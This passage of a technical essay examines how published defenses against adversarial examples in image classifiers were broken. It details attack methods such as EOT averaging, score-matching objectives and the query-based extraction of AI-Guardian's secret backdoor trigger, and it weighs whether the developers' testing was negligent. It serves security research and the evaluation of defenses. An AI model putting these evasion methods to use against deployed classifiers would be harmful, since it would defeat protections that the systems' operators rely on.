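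Two existing checks would have revealed the problem. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, and the original attack found only 60 percent of the flaws planted by Zimmermann and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues then lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy in stages, using 100 test images. PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0 percent. Building the adversarial examples on a copy of the defense that used a simple average instead of CrossMax reduced it to 32.6 percent, and adding EOT reduced it to 27.5 percent. More steps, more random draws and a different loss function brought it to 11.3 percent, and combining this attack with another team's brought it to 10.9 percent.

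None of these techniques was new, so the developers cannot cite novelty as an excuse. They based their claim on a standard attack and an encouraging visual property, although the 2019 guidelines had explicitly warned that standard attacks might fail on new defenses. By that standard the validation was inadequate, even if the developers' confidence was sincere. The visual evidence makes their mistake easier to understand, but it was not a substitute for the missing test.

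**Dummy classes.** A dummy-class defense gives every real class a partner. A model with ten classes has twenty outputs, and if the highest score belongs to "dummy cat", the model answers "cat". Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards the dummy. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why this defeats AutoAttack. With *K* real classes and the dummy for class *y* at position *y* + *K*, a standard attack aims for

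$$z_y < \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

but the answer changes only if

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

Suppose a model shown a picture of a cat gives "cat" a score of 2, "dummy cat" 5 and "dog" 3. The attack has reached its goal because another output scores higher than "cat", but the model counts "dummy cat" as "cat" and so still answers "cat". All four attacks in AutoAttack share this goal, so comparing their results does not expose the mistake. The defense also appears to satisfy all three of RobustBench's entry rules.

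Yu and colleagues' attack lowered the scores of both the real class and its dummy, giving more weight at each step to whichever was higher. On CIFAR-10, it outperformed AutoAttack's 4,900 steps in three steps or fewer. They say the defense deliberately exploits the standard test, but their measurements show only that it has this effect. Wang and colleagues, who developed the defense, had presented it as a way to reduce how much accuracy adversarial training loses on ordinary inputs.

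The attack was new in 2026, but the need for it was foreseeable. Under the 2019 checklist, developers should attack the full defense and adapt the loss so that it causes an actual misclassification. Here the condition for misclassification follows directly from the developers' own rule for turning scores into answers. A developer who relied on AutoAttack alone would have been negligent despite passing the field's most widely used test.

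### When the attack software is faulty

Even a suitable attack can fail because of the code that runs it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks under the same limit on computation. For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy against the size of the allowed change and combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve comes to the combined one. A score of 100 percent means the attack matches the best known result at every size.

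The automatic version of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26 percent in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Naming a respected attack in a paper is therefore weak evidence of care unless the developer also identifies the code and settings. Even a high-scoring attack might miss a weakness in a new defense, because their benchmark compares attacks only with one another, on a fixed set of networks, and all the attacks might miss the same weakness.

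Some software faults excuse a developer. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most popular libraries returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had fooled the model. Like Dr Graham, a developer who used one of these libraries before they published this in 2021 relied on a normal precaution with a hidden defect. The excuse is weaker if the fault is so large that the attack would also fail on an undefended network, because Carlini and colleagues had already recommended trying attacks on similar models without the defense.

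People who claim to break a defense need the same care. In the first version of their attack on Ensemble everything everywhere, Zhang and colleagues ran several stages in sequence and measured each change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change grew to up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the attackers corrected their results. For the new version, they saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defense and data.

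## Defenses that were tested against tailored attacks and still fell

The main advice in the 2019 guidelines was that developers should attack their own defenses, and most began to do so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, even though nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks and reported that their defense survived. Most of these developers had sincerely tried to break their own work, but not well enough. Whether their testing met the standard of care depends on what was missing from each attempt.

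### Thirteen defenses and thirteen breaks

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. They wanted each to illustrate a different idea, so if they expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They reported on every defense they selected, so they did not leave out any that survived. But the sample was not random, so we cannot infer from their breaking all thirteen what share of all published defenses fail.

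They estimated that developers tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. By Carlini's count, only three of the thirteen papers lacked such an attack. All the developers published their code or supplied it on request.

Tramèr and colleagues report that they contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed the results, and the other did not reply. These breaks are therefore better supported than the 2018 attack on activation pruning, which used a faulty copy of the defense. A developer who confirms a break concedes that the claim was false, but not that the testing was careless.

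The table shows four of the defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the developers' figure for a comparable network without the defense.

| Defense | What it does | Developers' result | Under the new attack | Without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Silences all but the strongest neurons | 50.7% accuracy | 0.16% | 43.6% |
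| The Odds are Odd | Flags images whose scores react oddly to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | not applicable |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 40.8% accuracy | 13% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | As above, with a faster way of rebuilding | 51.9% accuracy | 32% | 45.0% |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | Blends the image with other images | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% | 42.5% |

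### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) made each layer of a network keep only its *k* largest values, for instance the top tenth, and set the rest to zero. An ordinary layer passes every positive value on to the next layer.

Suppose *k* is 2 and a layer produces the values 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1. It passes on 5 and 3.01 and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can reverse the order of the middle two, so that the layer passes on the third neuron's value instead of the second's. If the next layer multiplies the second neuron by 1 and the third by −1, their combined contribution jumps from about 3 to about −3. In a wide network, these jumps are so dense around every image that the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away.

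The developers wanted this effect. They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken defenses that obfuscate gradients, but argued that theirs was different because it destroys the gradient instead of hiding it. They knew of no smooth approximation that would allow a BPDA attack, and expected the errors in any approximation to accumulate across layers until the attack failed.

Their white-box tests were standard attacks with few steps, 40 for PGD and 20 for most of the others. Two of these attacks look for small L2 changes, although the claim concerned L-infinity changes. Their black-box tests were transfer attacks, and they called transfer from a separately trained copy of the same network the strongest black-box attack. They cited two attacks that query the model and need only its final label, but ran neither. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls their transfer test weak and notes that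 they did not consider an attacker who can query the model.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why the transfer test was inconclusive. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random weights, so adversarial examples made for one often fail on the other. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such a test can hardly refute Xiao and colleagues' claim of 50 percent robust accuracy.

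When the attackers ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and adversarial examples turned up seemingly by chance. So instead of relying on the gradient at a single point, they estimated the slope of the loss across the whole neighbourhood. Each estimate combined results from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, with changes about as large as the perturbation budget. After 100 steps of this attack, the defended network's accuracy was 0.16 percent with adversarial training and zero without it, so the defense had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training gives an ordinary network.

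The developers argued that BPDA would fail because errors accumulate when it approximates individual layers. This attack doesn't approximate individual layers, so it doesn't contradict their argument. But they treated their reasons for expecting one known attack to fail as reasons to expect all gradient estimates to fail.

### The Odds are Odd

The detector in Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and watches how the network's scores change. Let *z*ᵧ be the score of the predicted class and *z*ᵢ the score of a rival. Apart from a rescaling, the detector measures how much of the predicted class's lead the noise removes on average:

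$$\big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

The detector rejects an image if the predicted class's lead over any rival class falls by more than a threshold. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99 percent of PGD examples in their main test and falsely flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary images. They added that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector."

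A made-up example shows why the detector catches ordinary attacks. Suppose it flags any image whose lead drops by more than 3 when noise is added. A normal photograph's lead might drop from 8 to 7, so it passes. PGD pushes the wrong class as high as it can, which produces an overconfident example whose lead might drop from 30 to 22, a loss of 8. The C&W attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves a fragile example whose lead might drop from 0.1 to −5, a loss of 5.1.

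Roth and colleagues tried a tailored attack that combined PGD with EOT to make the adversarial examples withstand noise. The examples were no longer fragile, but the model was still overconfident on them because the attack still maximized the wrong class's score.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They took an ordinary image *x*ₜ from another class and searched for an altered image whose scores match it:

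$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

The attack produced images whose scores matched those of a normal photograph, so the classifier was not overconfident about them and they were not close to the decision boundary. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17 percent of them. A more elaborate detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10 percent, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. When the attackers also averaged the score-matching objective over the noise, detection fell to zero.

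In 2015, Sabour and colleagues had described attacks that imitate another image's internal representation, in a paper that Roth and colleagues cited. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already bypassed the detector with a very similar attack, five months after Roth and colleagues posted their paper. So researchers other than the four who wrote the 2020 study were able to find the weakness.

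### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes random pixels from an image, about half of them in the most robust version, and fills the gaps by matrix estimation. This technique treats the image as a grid of numbers and estimates the missing ones using the few broad patterns that account for most of a natural photograph. Deletion is meant to break up the attacker's carefully arranged changes, and reconstruction to restore the main shapes.

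Tramèr and colleagues call the evaluation of ME-Net fairly thorough. ME-Net's developers ran BPDA for 1,000 steps, when by their account earlier defenses had faced at most 40. They also used two kinds of attack that query the model, restarted their white-box attack up to 50 times, and designed two more attacks specifically for ME-Net.

ME-Net's evaluation did not average over the random deletions. BPDA handles the reconstruction, but ME-Net also deletes different pixels each time it runs, so the attack needs EOT as well. Restarting the attack 50 times does not replace this averaging, because each step still uses a single set of deletions. The failure of the query attacks was also weak evidence of robustness, since randomness alone usually defeats them.

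The two tailored attacks did no better than plain BPDA. Without adversarial training, they left accuracy at 41.5 and 64.9 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for BPDA. One attacked the reconstructed image and applied the resulting change to the original. The other restricted the attack to the broad patterns that ME-Net preserves. Both accounted for ME-Net's reconstruction but not its randomness.

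Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random sets of deletions at each step. The accuracy of the version with the faster reconstruction method fell from 35 to 15 percent without adversarial training, and from 50 to 32 percent with it. The adversarially trained version was therefore less robust than a network with adversarial training alone, probably because the developers had trained it on examples from the same weak attack.

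This omission is hard to excuse because the remedy was in a paper that Yang and colleagues relied on. They took BPDA from Athalye and colleagues, who had combined it with EOT to break total variance minimization, another defense that drops random pixels and fills the gaps. Yang and colleagues even compared their own defense with that one.

One of those comparisons does count in their favour. Their own attack, without any averaging, cut the accuracy of total variance minimization to 0.4 percent. That defense is similar to ME-Net, so they had some reason to think the attack would also expose any weakness in ME-Net.

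When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the network directly, they could not push its accuracy below 10 percent, while an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero. Training on damaged and rebuilt images had apparently taught the network slightly more robust features, as the developers had hoped, but the effect was much smaller than they claimed.

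### Mixup Inference

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blend each input with other images before classifying it. The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested mixes 60 percent of the input with 40 percent of a random image from another predicted class, does this 15 times, and averages the network's answers. In symbols, each blend is

$$\tilde{x}_k=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)s_k,\qquad \lambda=0.6$$

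where *s*ₖ is the random image. An adversarial change shrinks by the same factor, so a change of 8/255 has a size of only 4.8/255 in the blend. Blending also moves the input far from the point for which the attacker designed the change. Pang and colleagues argued that randomness drawn from the whole dataset would make adaptive attacks less effective than they are against noise added near the original image.

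Much of the paper concerns an attacker who does not know about the blending. Against that attacker, the strongest model kept 63.4 percent accuracy, compared with 42.5 percent without blending. The adaptive attack reduced the strongest model's accuracy to roughly 57 percent.

The paper describes this adaptive attack in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the attacker creates several adversarial examples with separate PGD runs and averages them. In the appendix, the attacker runs PGD once and averages the gradient over several blends at every step. Tramèr and colleagues checked the code and found that the developers had run the version in the main text.

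An attack that ignores the blending produces changes that do not work against it, and averaging several of these changes can cancel out whatever useful parts they have. EOT avoids this by averaging the gradient at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the complete defense, with fresh random images at each of 50 steps, accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, only 1.4 points above that of the model without blending (42.5 percent).

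### The recurring faults

Tramèr and colleagues draw one general rule from the thirteen cases, that an attack should be as simple as possible, since every added component is another place for errors. Under it they list six themes:

- **Attack the whole defense.** The developers of a defense that compresses images with a Fourier transform tested it on examples made for the undefended network. Every step of the compression had a usable gradient, and an attack that included it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network.
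- **Find the parts that matter.** One defense combined three networks and four scores for each class. Only one of the scores differed much between classes, and targeting it was enough to fool the classifier.
- **Choose a suitable objective.** Matching another image's scores beat The Odds are Odd after the usual objective had failed.
- **Make sure that a higher loss means a better attack.** Otherwise even a perfect search may end at an image the model classifies correctly.
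- **Try different search methods, and run them for long enough.** For the ensemble that its developers had tested with ten steps of PGD, merely tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent.
- **Train against a strong attack.** ME-Net's developers did not, and neither had those of thermometer encoding.

Developers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and reused it without adapting it to their own defense. BPDA alone had broken PixelDefend, but it addressed only one of the two obstacles to attacking ME-Net.

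The fourth theme concerns a subtler mistake, which is to use an attack whose loss can increase without bringing the model closer to an error. Yin and colleagues also made this mistake when they tested Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defense they published in 2020. In one version, each class has its own detector, and the model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Their attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 5 from the cat detector and 3 from the dog detector. An attack that raises both scores by 3 doubles its loss from 3 to 6, but the model still answers "cat". Tramèr and colleagues raised the score of one wrong class relative to all the others, tried each wrong class in turn, and reduced accuracy from 55 to 37 percent.

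### The case for negligence

The argument that these developers were negligent has four premises:

1. The tools for a better test were already public.
2. Researchers already knew that defenses fail in this way.
3. The developers knew it too, because they discussed it in their papers.
4. A competent researcher with that knowledge would have used those tools.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Tramèr and colleagues say they used only well-known techniques, and describe the problem as "methodological rather than technical." In 2018, by contrast, attackers had to invent BPDA. The one small exception is the attack that fully broke the ensemble. It did not exist when the ensemble's developers published, but older methods had already cut the ensemble's accuracy to 7 percent.

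Carlini supports the second premise by saying that defenses were failing "in just the same way as before," meaning that they made it hard for an attack to follow the gradient. This describes k-Winners-Take-All exactly and the random defenses fairly well. It does not fit The Odds are Odd or Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, where the search worked but optimized the wrong objective. The 2020 paper calls badly chosen objectives a separate and deeper problem than losses that are hard to optimize. So the premise, as Carlini states it, holds for many of the thirteen defenses but not all.

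Carlini was most worried by the papers' long arguments that their defenses avoided the known flaw. Xiao and colleagues made this argument by distinguishing destroyed gradients from hidden ones, and Yang and colleagues made it by presenting ME-Net as the first preprocessing defense to survive BPDA. These passages show that the developers knew about the flaw, but not that they were reckless, since they seem to have believed their own arguments. Still, their arguments were predictions, and they had the means to test them.

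The last premise depends on what competence requires and how much work the missing tests would have taken. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defenses, so the likely harm, Learned Hand's *L*, was modest and fell mostly on other researchers. The burden of testing, *B*, was also small for Mixup Inference, because averaging gradients instead of finished images requires little new code. Averaging over 40 sets of deletions makes each step of the attack on ME-Net take about 40 times as much computation, but a developer can run it on a few hundred images instead of the whole test set. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed much more computation, with two million altered copies for each image, though the developers could have started with the less demanding query attacks they had cited.

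### Whether the missing attacks took expert skill

Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. That is a good reason to doubt that the right test was obvious in every case. But each developer had only one defense to break, and for ME-Net and Mixup Inference the relevant advice, to average the gradient over the defense's random choices, was specific and already in print.

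They also hold that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AutoAttack's results on four of the same defenses support them. In two cases it only partly succeeded where the tailored attacks succeeded completely. If testing requires judgment, a developer can use good judgment and still miss something. The standard of care already allows for this, because it depends on what a competent tester would have done, not on whether the developer ran a particular tool.

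The most serious objection is that the comparison may be with the wrong people. Three of the four attackers had helped write the 2019 guidelines, and few researchers had broken as many defenses. Carlini himself writes that proper evaluation "truly is difficult", especially for machine learning researchers who have not learned to think like an attacker. A standard that only he and his co-authors could meet would be one of excellence, which negligence law does not require.

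This objection succeeds in some cases. Tramèr and colleagues say that they at first expected Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to resist their attacks, and that its developers seemed to have done everything right. If a test looked sound to experts before they studied it closely, an ordinary competent researcher could reasonably have thought it sound too. The objection is much weaker where the missing step was part of a published recipe that the developers cited, because following a recipe for a closely related defense takes less skill than inventing one.

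### Effort, competence and honest failure

An inadequate test is negligent validation whether the developer did not try hard enough or tried hard but lacked the necessary skill. Readers who rely on a claim of robustness are equally misled in both cases, and a newcomer to security who makes such a claim has taken on a security tester's job. Someone who cannot do that job well can find a collaborator who can, or claim only that the defense resisted the particular attacks they ran. If a developer tested with ordinary professional skill and still missed the flaw, the overclaim is an honest error.

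The distinction between effort and skill still matters for blame. A developer who leaves out a test they know about has made a choice, but one who runs the wrong test in good faith may not realise that anything is missing. Rosen doubts that anyone is to blame in cases like the second.

K-Winners-Take-All is mainly a failure of effort. Xiao and colleagues ran many experiments and proved theorems about why their network would frustrate attacks, but put little work into finding an attack that would succeed. They designed the defense to disable gradients, yet tested it mostly with gradient-based attacks. All their white-box attacks were standard ones, so Carlini's count of only three papers without an adaptive attack seems too low.

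The problem with Mixup Inference was competence. Pang and colleagues knew they needed an adaptive attack, and their appendix describes a sound one, but they ran a different attack that could not adequately test the defense. The guidelines had recommended averaging over a defense's randomness seven months before the paper appeared. Whether the developers misunderstood the method or made a coding error, a competent check of the code against the appendix would have revealed the mismatch.

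ME-Net's developers tested more than most of their contemporaries, so they cannot be accused of laziness, but they missed one step. That step had already broken a defense of nearly the same design, so this omission, too, was a lapse in competence. Their success against that earlier defense makes the lapse easier to understand.

The Odds are Odd comes closest of the four to an honest error. Roth and colleagues designed an attack for their own detector, and the attack's flaw becomes clear only when overconfidence is separated from fragility. Their paper came out in the same month as the 2019 guidelines, so they could hardly have followed them. But they cited a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors with attacks tailored to what each one measured. A competent tester who knew that work would have designed the attack to keep the detector's measure low. The testing therefore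 fell somewhat short, and the claim that no informed attacker could evade the detector went far beyond what the testing supported.

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is a better example of failure despite competent effort. Its developers kept the defense simple and wrote an attack that targeted all of it. They also showed that changing an image to raise a detector's score produced recognisable features of that class, as expected of a robust model. Their mistake was in the exact form of the attack's loss. Part of the robustness they claimed was real.

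## Warning signs in the developers' own results

Tramèr and colleagues had to design an attack for each defense they broke. For some other defenses, the published results were impossible, so a reader could tell that the testing had failed without running an attack. Two papers with such results appeared in consecutive years at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

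### The grey-image argument

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each one by up to 0.5 (an L-infinity budget of 0.5). Black pixels (0) and white pixels (1) can both reach 0.5, and every other value starts closer to it. The attacker can therefore turn every image in the test set into the same plain grey picture.

A model that gives the same answer whenever it sees the same picture now gives one answer for the whole test set. If there are ten equally common classes, it is right on 10 percent of the images. Randomness does not help. If the model answers class *i* with probability *p*ᵢ when it sees the grey picture, its expected accuracy is

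$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{10}\,p_i=\frac{1}{10}$$

So no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10 percent at this budget. (A detector can escape the argument by refusing to classify the grey picture.)

In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a defense that filters an input's frequencies and then reconstructs the input before classifying it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that one of their figures shows about 92.66 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With ten equal classes, the limit on robust accuracy at that budget is 10 percent, so the attack must have failed on at least 82.66 percent of the test images even though they were vulnerable. That is about nine in ten of the images counted as robust. Even with only two equal classes, the limit would be 50 percent.

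Similar reasoning gives other limits. At a budget of 1.0, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so a working attack always succeeds. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from a handwritten MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can truthfully claim to force larger changes than that. An attacker can also leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

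Some figures are merely implausible. People can often still read MNIST digits under L-infinity noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.2 would therefore be suspicious, though it would not prove that the test had failed.

An impossible figure at a budget of 0.5 shows that the attack failed at that budget, but it does not refute a claim about a budget of 8/255. The cause may be harmless. For instance, ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, or about 0.08, whatever the budget. The measured accuracy would stop falling at budgets above 20/255, although the test at 8/255 might be sound. But the developer has to find out whether this is the explanation. Until then, nobody has good reason to trust the attack's other results.

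### AI-Guardian

Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, built a defense out of a backdoor, which is normally a form of sabotage. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that stays dormant until an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Zhu and colleagues put a backdoor into their own model and kept three things secret: a mask *M* that marks which pixels the trigger covers, a pattern *Z* that fills those pixels, and a permutation *P* that exchanges the class labels. Adding the trigger to an image *x* gives

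$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z$$

where *M* is 1 for the pixels that stay and 0 for those that the trigger covers. Training teaches the model *f* to give the true label *y* for a plain image and the label *P*(*y*) for an image with the trigger. In use, the system adds the trigger to every input and translates the answer back:

$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

If *P* turns 3 into 7, the model outputs "7" for a 3 with the trigger, and the system reports "3". Adversarial changes that fool the model without the trigger usually stop working once the trigger is present. Zhu and colleagues reported that the defense cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3 to 3.2 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.9 percent.

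AI-Guardian's developers listed the need to keep the trigger secure as a limitation, but argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get it. They also reported that existing tools for finding backdoors could not recover the trigger. Those tools generally search for a pattern that sends every image to the same label, while AI-Guardian's trigger sends each class to a different label, so their failure was weak evidence that the trigger was secure.

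In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three secrets without hacking a server. He assumed the attacker has the model *f* and can send images to the defended system and see its scores.

1. **The mask.** Covered pixels have no effect on the system's answer. Carlini submitted a black image, then images with a single white pixel, one for each position. Wherever the scores stayed the same, the trigger covered that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this took 785 queries.
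2. **The permutation.** Training had taught *f* to switch from each class to its partner when a particular pattern appears, so the partner should be the easiest wrong answer to produce. For every pair of classes, Carlini used ten steps of PGD to look for one change that would turn images of the first class into the second. The easiest target for each class was its partner. This step needed no queries.
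3. **The pattern.** He adjusted a guessed pattern until his own copy of the system gave the same scores as the real one. Each answer contains ten scores, so about 78 answers were enough, and he could reuse those from the first step.

Each step worked perfectly on 100 models with different secrets. On the models Zhu and colleagues released, at a budget of 0.25, the final attack produced the intended wrong label 92 percent of the time and reduced accuracy to zero. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions, and he said the break needed no new ideas.

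Carlini had picked this defense partly because he thought it was "obviously insecure". He based this judgment largely on the developers' own results, which are shown beside Sabre's in the table.

| Defense | What the attacker may change | Developers' result | What a working attack would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Guardian | Every pixel by up to 2.0 | Attack success of at most 30% | 100% success |
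| AI-Guardian, MNIST | Every pixel by up to 1.0 | Under 10% success, after 20% at a budget of 0.75 | 100% success |
| AI-Guardian | The central 90% of the image | Under 15% success | Close to 100%, though no strict limit applies |
| Sabre | Every pixel by up to 0.5 | About 92.66% accuracy | Accuracy no better than guessing |

A budget of 2.0 is twice the range of pixel values. A working attack could not produce the drop from 20 to under 10 percent either, because an attacker with the larger budget can reuse every example that worked with the smaller one. The result for the central 90 percent is conceivable only if the model has learned to classify digits and photographs by their borders.

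The validation of AI-Guardian was negligent. The defense depended entirely on a secret trigger, but it met neither of the conditions that the 2019 guidelines set for relying on a secret. Zhu and colleagues did not try to extract the trigger by querying the system, and replacing it means retraining the model, because the trigger is part of the model's training. Carlini's method needs the system's scores and would be much harder to use against a service that returned only labels, but the developers' figures would still be impossible if the scores were withheld.

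### Sabre

Carlini published his list of AI-Guardian's warning signs in July 2023. He suggested that the research community, and particularly the conference that had accepted AI-Guardian, find a better way to catch such papers. That conference also accepted Sabre for its next meeting.

The Sabre paper had other warning signs besides the figure at a budget of 0.5. Some of its reported accuracies were higher under attack than without one. Single-step attacks reduced accuracy more than iterative attacks did, which suggests gradient masking. Diallo and Patras claimed that the defense would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but they ran no adaptive attack.

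Sabre's developers also compared it with ME-Net without mentioning that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net in 2020. Carlini and colleagues had warned against this. If a defense claimed 99 percent accuracy and later work reduced it to 80, they wrote, later papers should report 80, because "the original result is wrong." The omission is no sign of bad faith, since an inflated figure for a rival does not make a new defense look better. But the omission matters because ME-Net also reconstructs its inputs, and the guidelines recommend trying the attacks that defeated similar defenses. Developers who had read about the break would have known which attacks to try first.

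Noticing these signs took little expertise. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist, the model identified the flaws in the paper's evaluation. One success does not show that GPT-4 was a reliable reviewer, since it might also raise false alarms about sound papers, but it does suggest that the developers could have found the problems in an afternoon. Checking a paper against a list is much easier than breaking a defense. An agent built for *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) broke 75 percent of defenses written as exercises but only 13 percent of real ones, and a stronger language model broke 21 percent of the real ones. Models have improved considerably since then.

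Carlini traced Sabre's results to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients. After he fixed one line, robust accuracy fell to 0 percent. One line can have this effect because the attack has no direction to follow if a single step of the backward pass wrongly returns zero. The model still classifies ordinary images as well as before, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not notice the bug.

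Diallo and Patras responded by changing the defense and adding a component their paper had not described. The new version had a second bug, and after Carlini changed one more line, its robust accuracy fell below the baseline. He posted his findings on 6 May 2024. The developers then changed the defense again, and he brought its accuracy back to 0 percent by disabling one line during the attack.

Diallo and Patras deserve credit for answering Carlini's criticism and for releasing their code, without which he could not have found the faulty line. Bugs are also ordinary mistakes. Carlini's own copy of activation pruning contained one in 2018, and he too overlooked a sign that should have alerted him to it. The case against Sabre's developers rests on their publishing results that should have led them to look for a bug, rather than on the bug itself.

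The conference kept the talk in its programme later that month. The paper's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has no withdrawal notice, so readers who find the paper there get no warning about its results. The organisers may have looked into the matter privately.

### Inferring carelessness from a result

Under the maxim *res ipsa loquitur*, which the court considered in *Roe*, an accident can itself be evidence of negligence. English judges first applied it in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from an upper floor and hit a passer-by. Nobody could say how it fell. Baron Pollock held that the owner had to explain the fall, because a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence and it would be preposterous to make the injured man find witnesses from the warehouse to prove it.

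To infer negligence from an accident, American courts traditionally require that the accident be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, that its cause was under the defendant's control, and that the injured person did not cause it. Under the New York State courts' *3.02 Res Ipsa Loquitor*, the defendant may offer evidence against the inference, and a jury may decline to draw it. Experts may testify if jurors need help to "bridge the gap" between common knowledge and a specialized field.

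Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, argued that the usual statement of the doctrine is misleading at best. Bayes' theorem shows what can go wrong. Let *N* stand for negligence and *E* for the event:

$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(\text{not }N\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid \text{not }N)}\times\frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not }N)}$$

If an event *E* is rare when people take care, then *P*(*E* | not *N*) is small, where *N* is negligence. Inferring negligence from the event also requires knowing how often the event happens when people are negligent and how common negligence is.

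As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all developers test carelessly, and that later attacks break 90 percent of the careless developers' defenses and 50 percent of the careful ones'. A break then raises the probability that a developer was careless from 50 to only 64 percent. Suppose also that 20 percent of careless developers publish an impossible figure, compared with 1 percent of careful ones. Such a figure raises the probability from 50 to 95 percent. If only a tenth of developers are careless, an impossible figure raises the probability from 10 to 69 percent, while a break raises it to only 17 percent.

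An impossible figure is therefore much better evidence of negligence than a break. A break can come from an attack that no competent researcher would have foreseen, but the grey-image argument doesn't depend on knowing about future attacks. Anyone could have worked it out before publication, and it was already in the 2019 guidelines. Most jurors would not see what is wrong with 92.66 percent at a budget of 0.5, but an expert could explain it to them in a minute.

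The requirement of control also fits, because a developer chooses the attack, runs it and decides what to publish, though the developer may rely on someone else's software. A developer can reasonably miss a fault in a standard library that leaves no visible trace, as Dr Graham missed the invisible cracks in the ampoules. But an impossible result is like a crack that anyone can see, so the developer had the chance to notice and investigate it, whoever caused the fault.

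The maxim applies only while the cause of an accident is unknown. In one English case, a bus veered across the road because of a flat tyre. Since the cause was known, the plaintiff could not rely on the maxim and had to prove that the company's negligence had led to the flat tyre. Similarly, before anyone had examined Sabre's code, the developers needed to explain its figures. Once Carlini had found the bug, the question was whether competent developers would have caught it before publishing. They would have, because the paper contained several independent signs that the attacks were not working.

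None of this suggests fraud. A developer who wanted to deceive readers would have left the 92.66 percent out of the figure, since it reveals the problem. Diallo and Patras published it, which suggests that they did not realise what it meant, and apparently the reviewers did not either. The reviewers' oversight makes the developers' mistake easier to understand, but a competent tester would still have noticed the problem.

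### After someone reports a break

A developer who receives a report of a break knows of a specific reason to think the claim is false, which puts them in the same position as a hospital after the 1951 warning about cracked ampoules. But the report may be wrong. The developers of activation pruning would have been justified in disputing the 2018 attack, which had not tested their real defense, and Fort found an error in the first attack on his. A developer may take the time needed to reproduce a break before conceding it, but should meanwhile tell anyone who asks about the defense that the result is in dispute.

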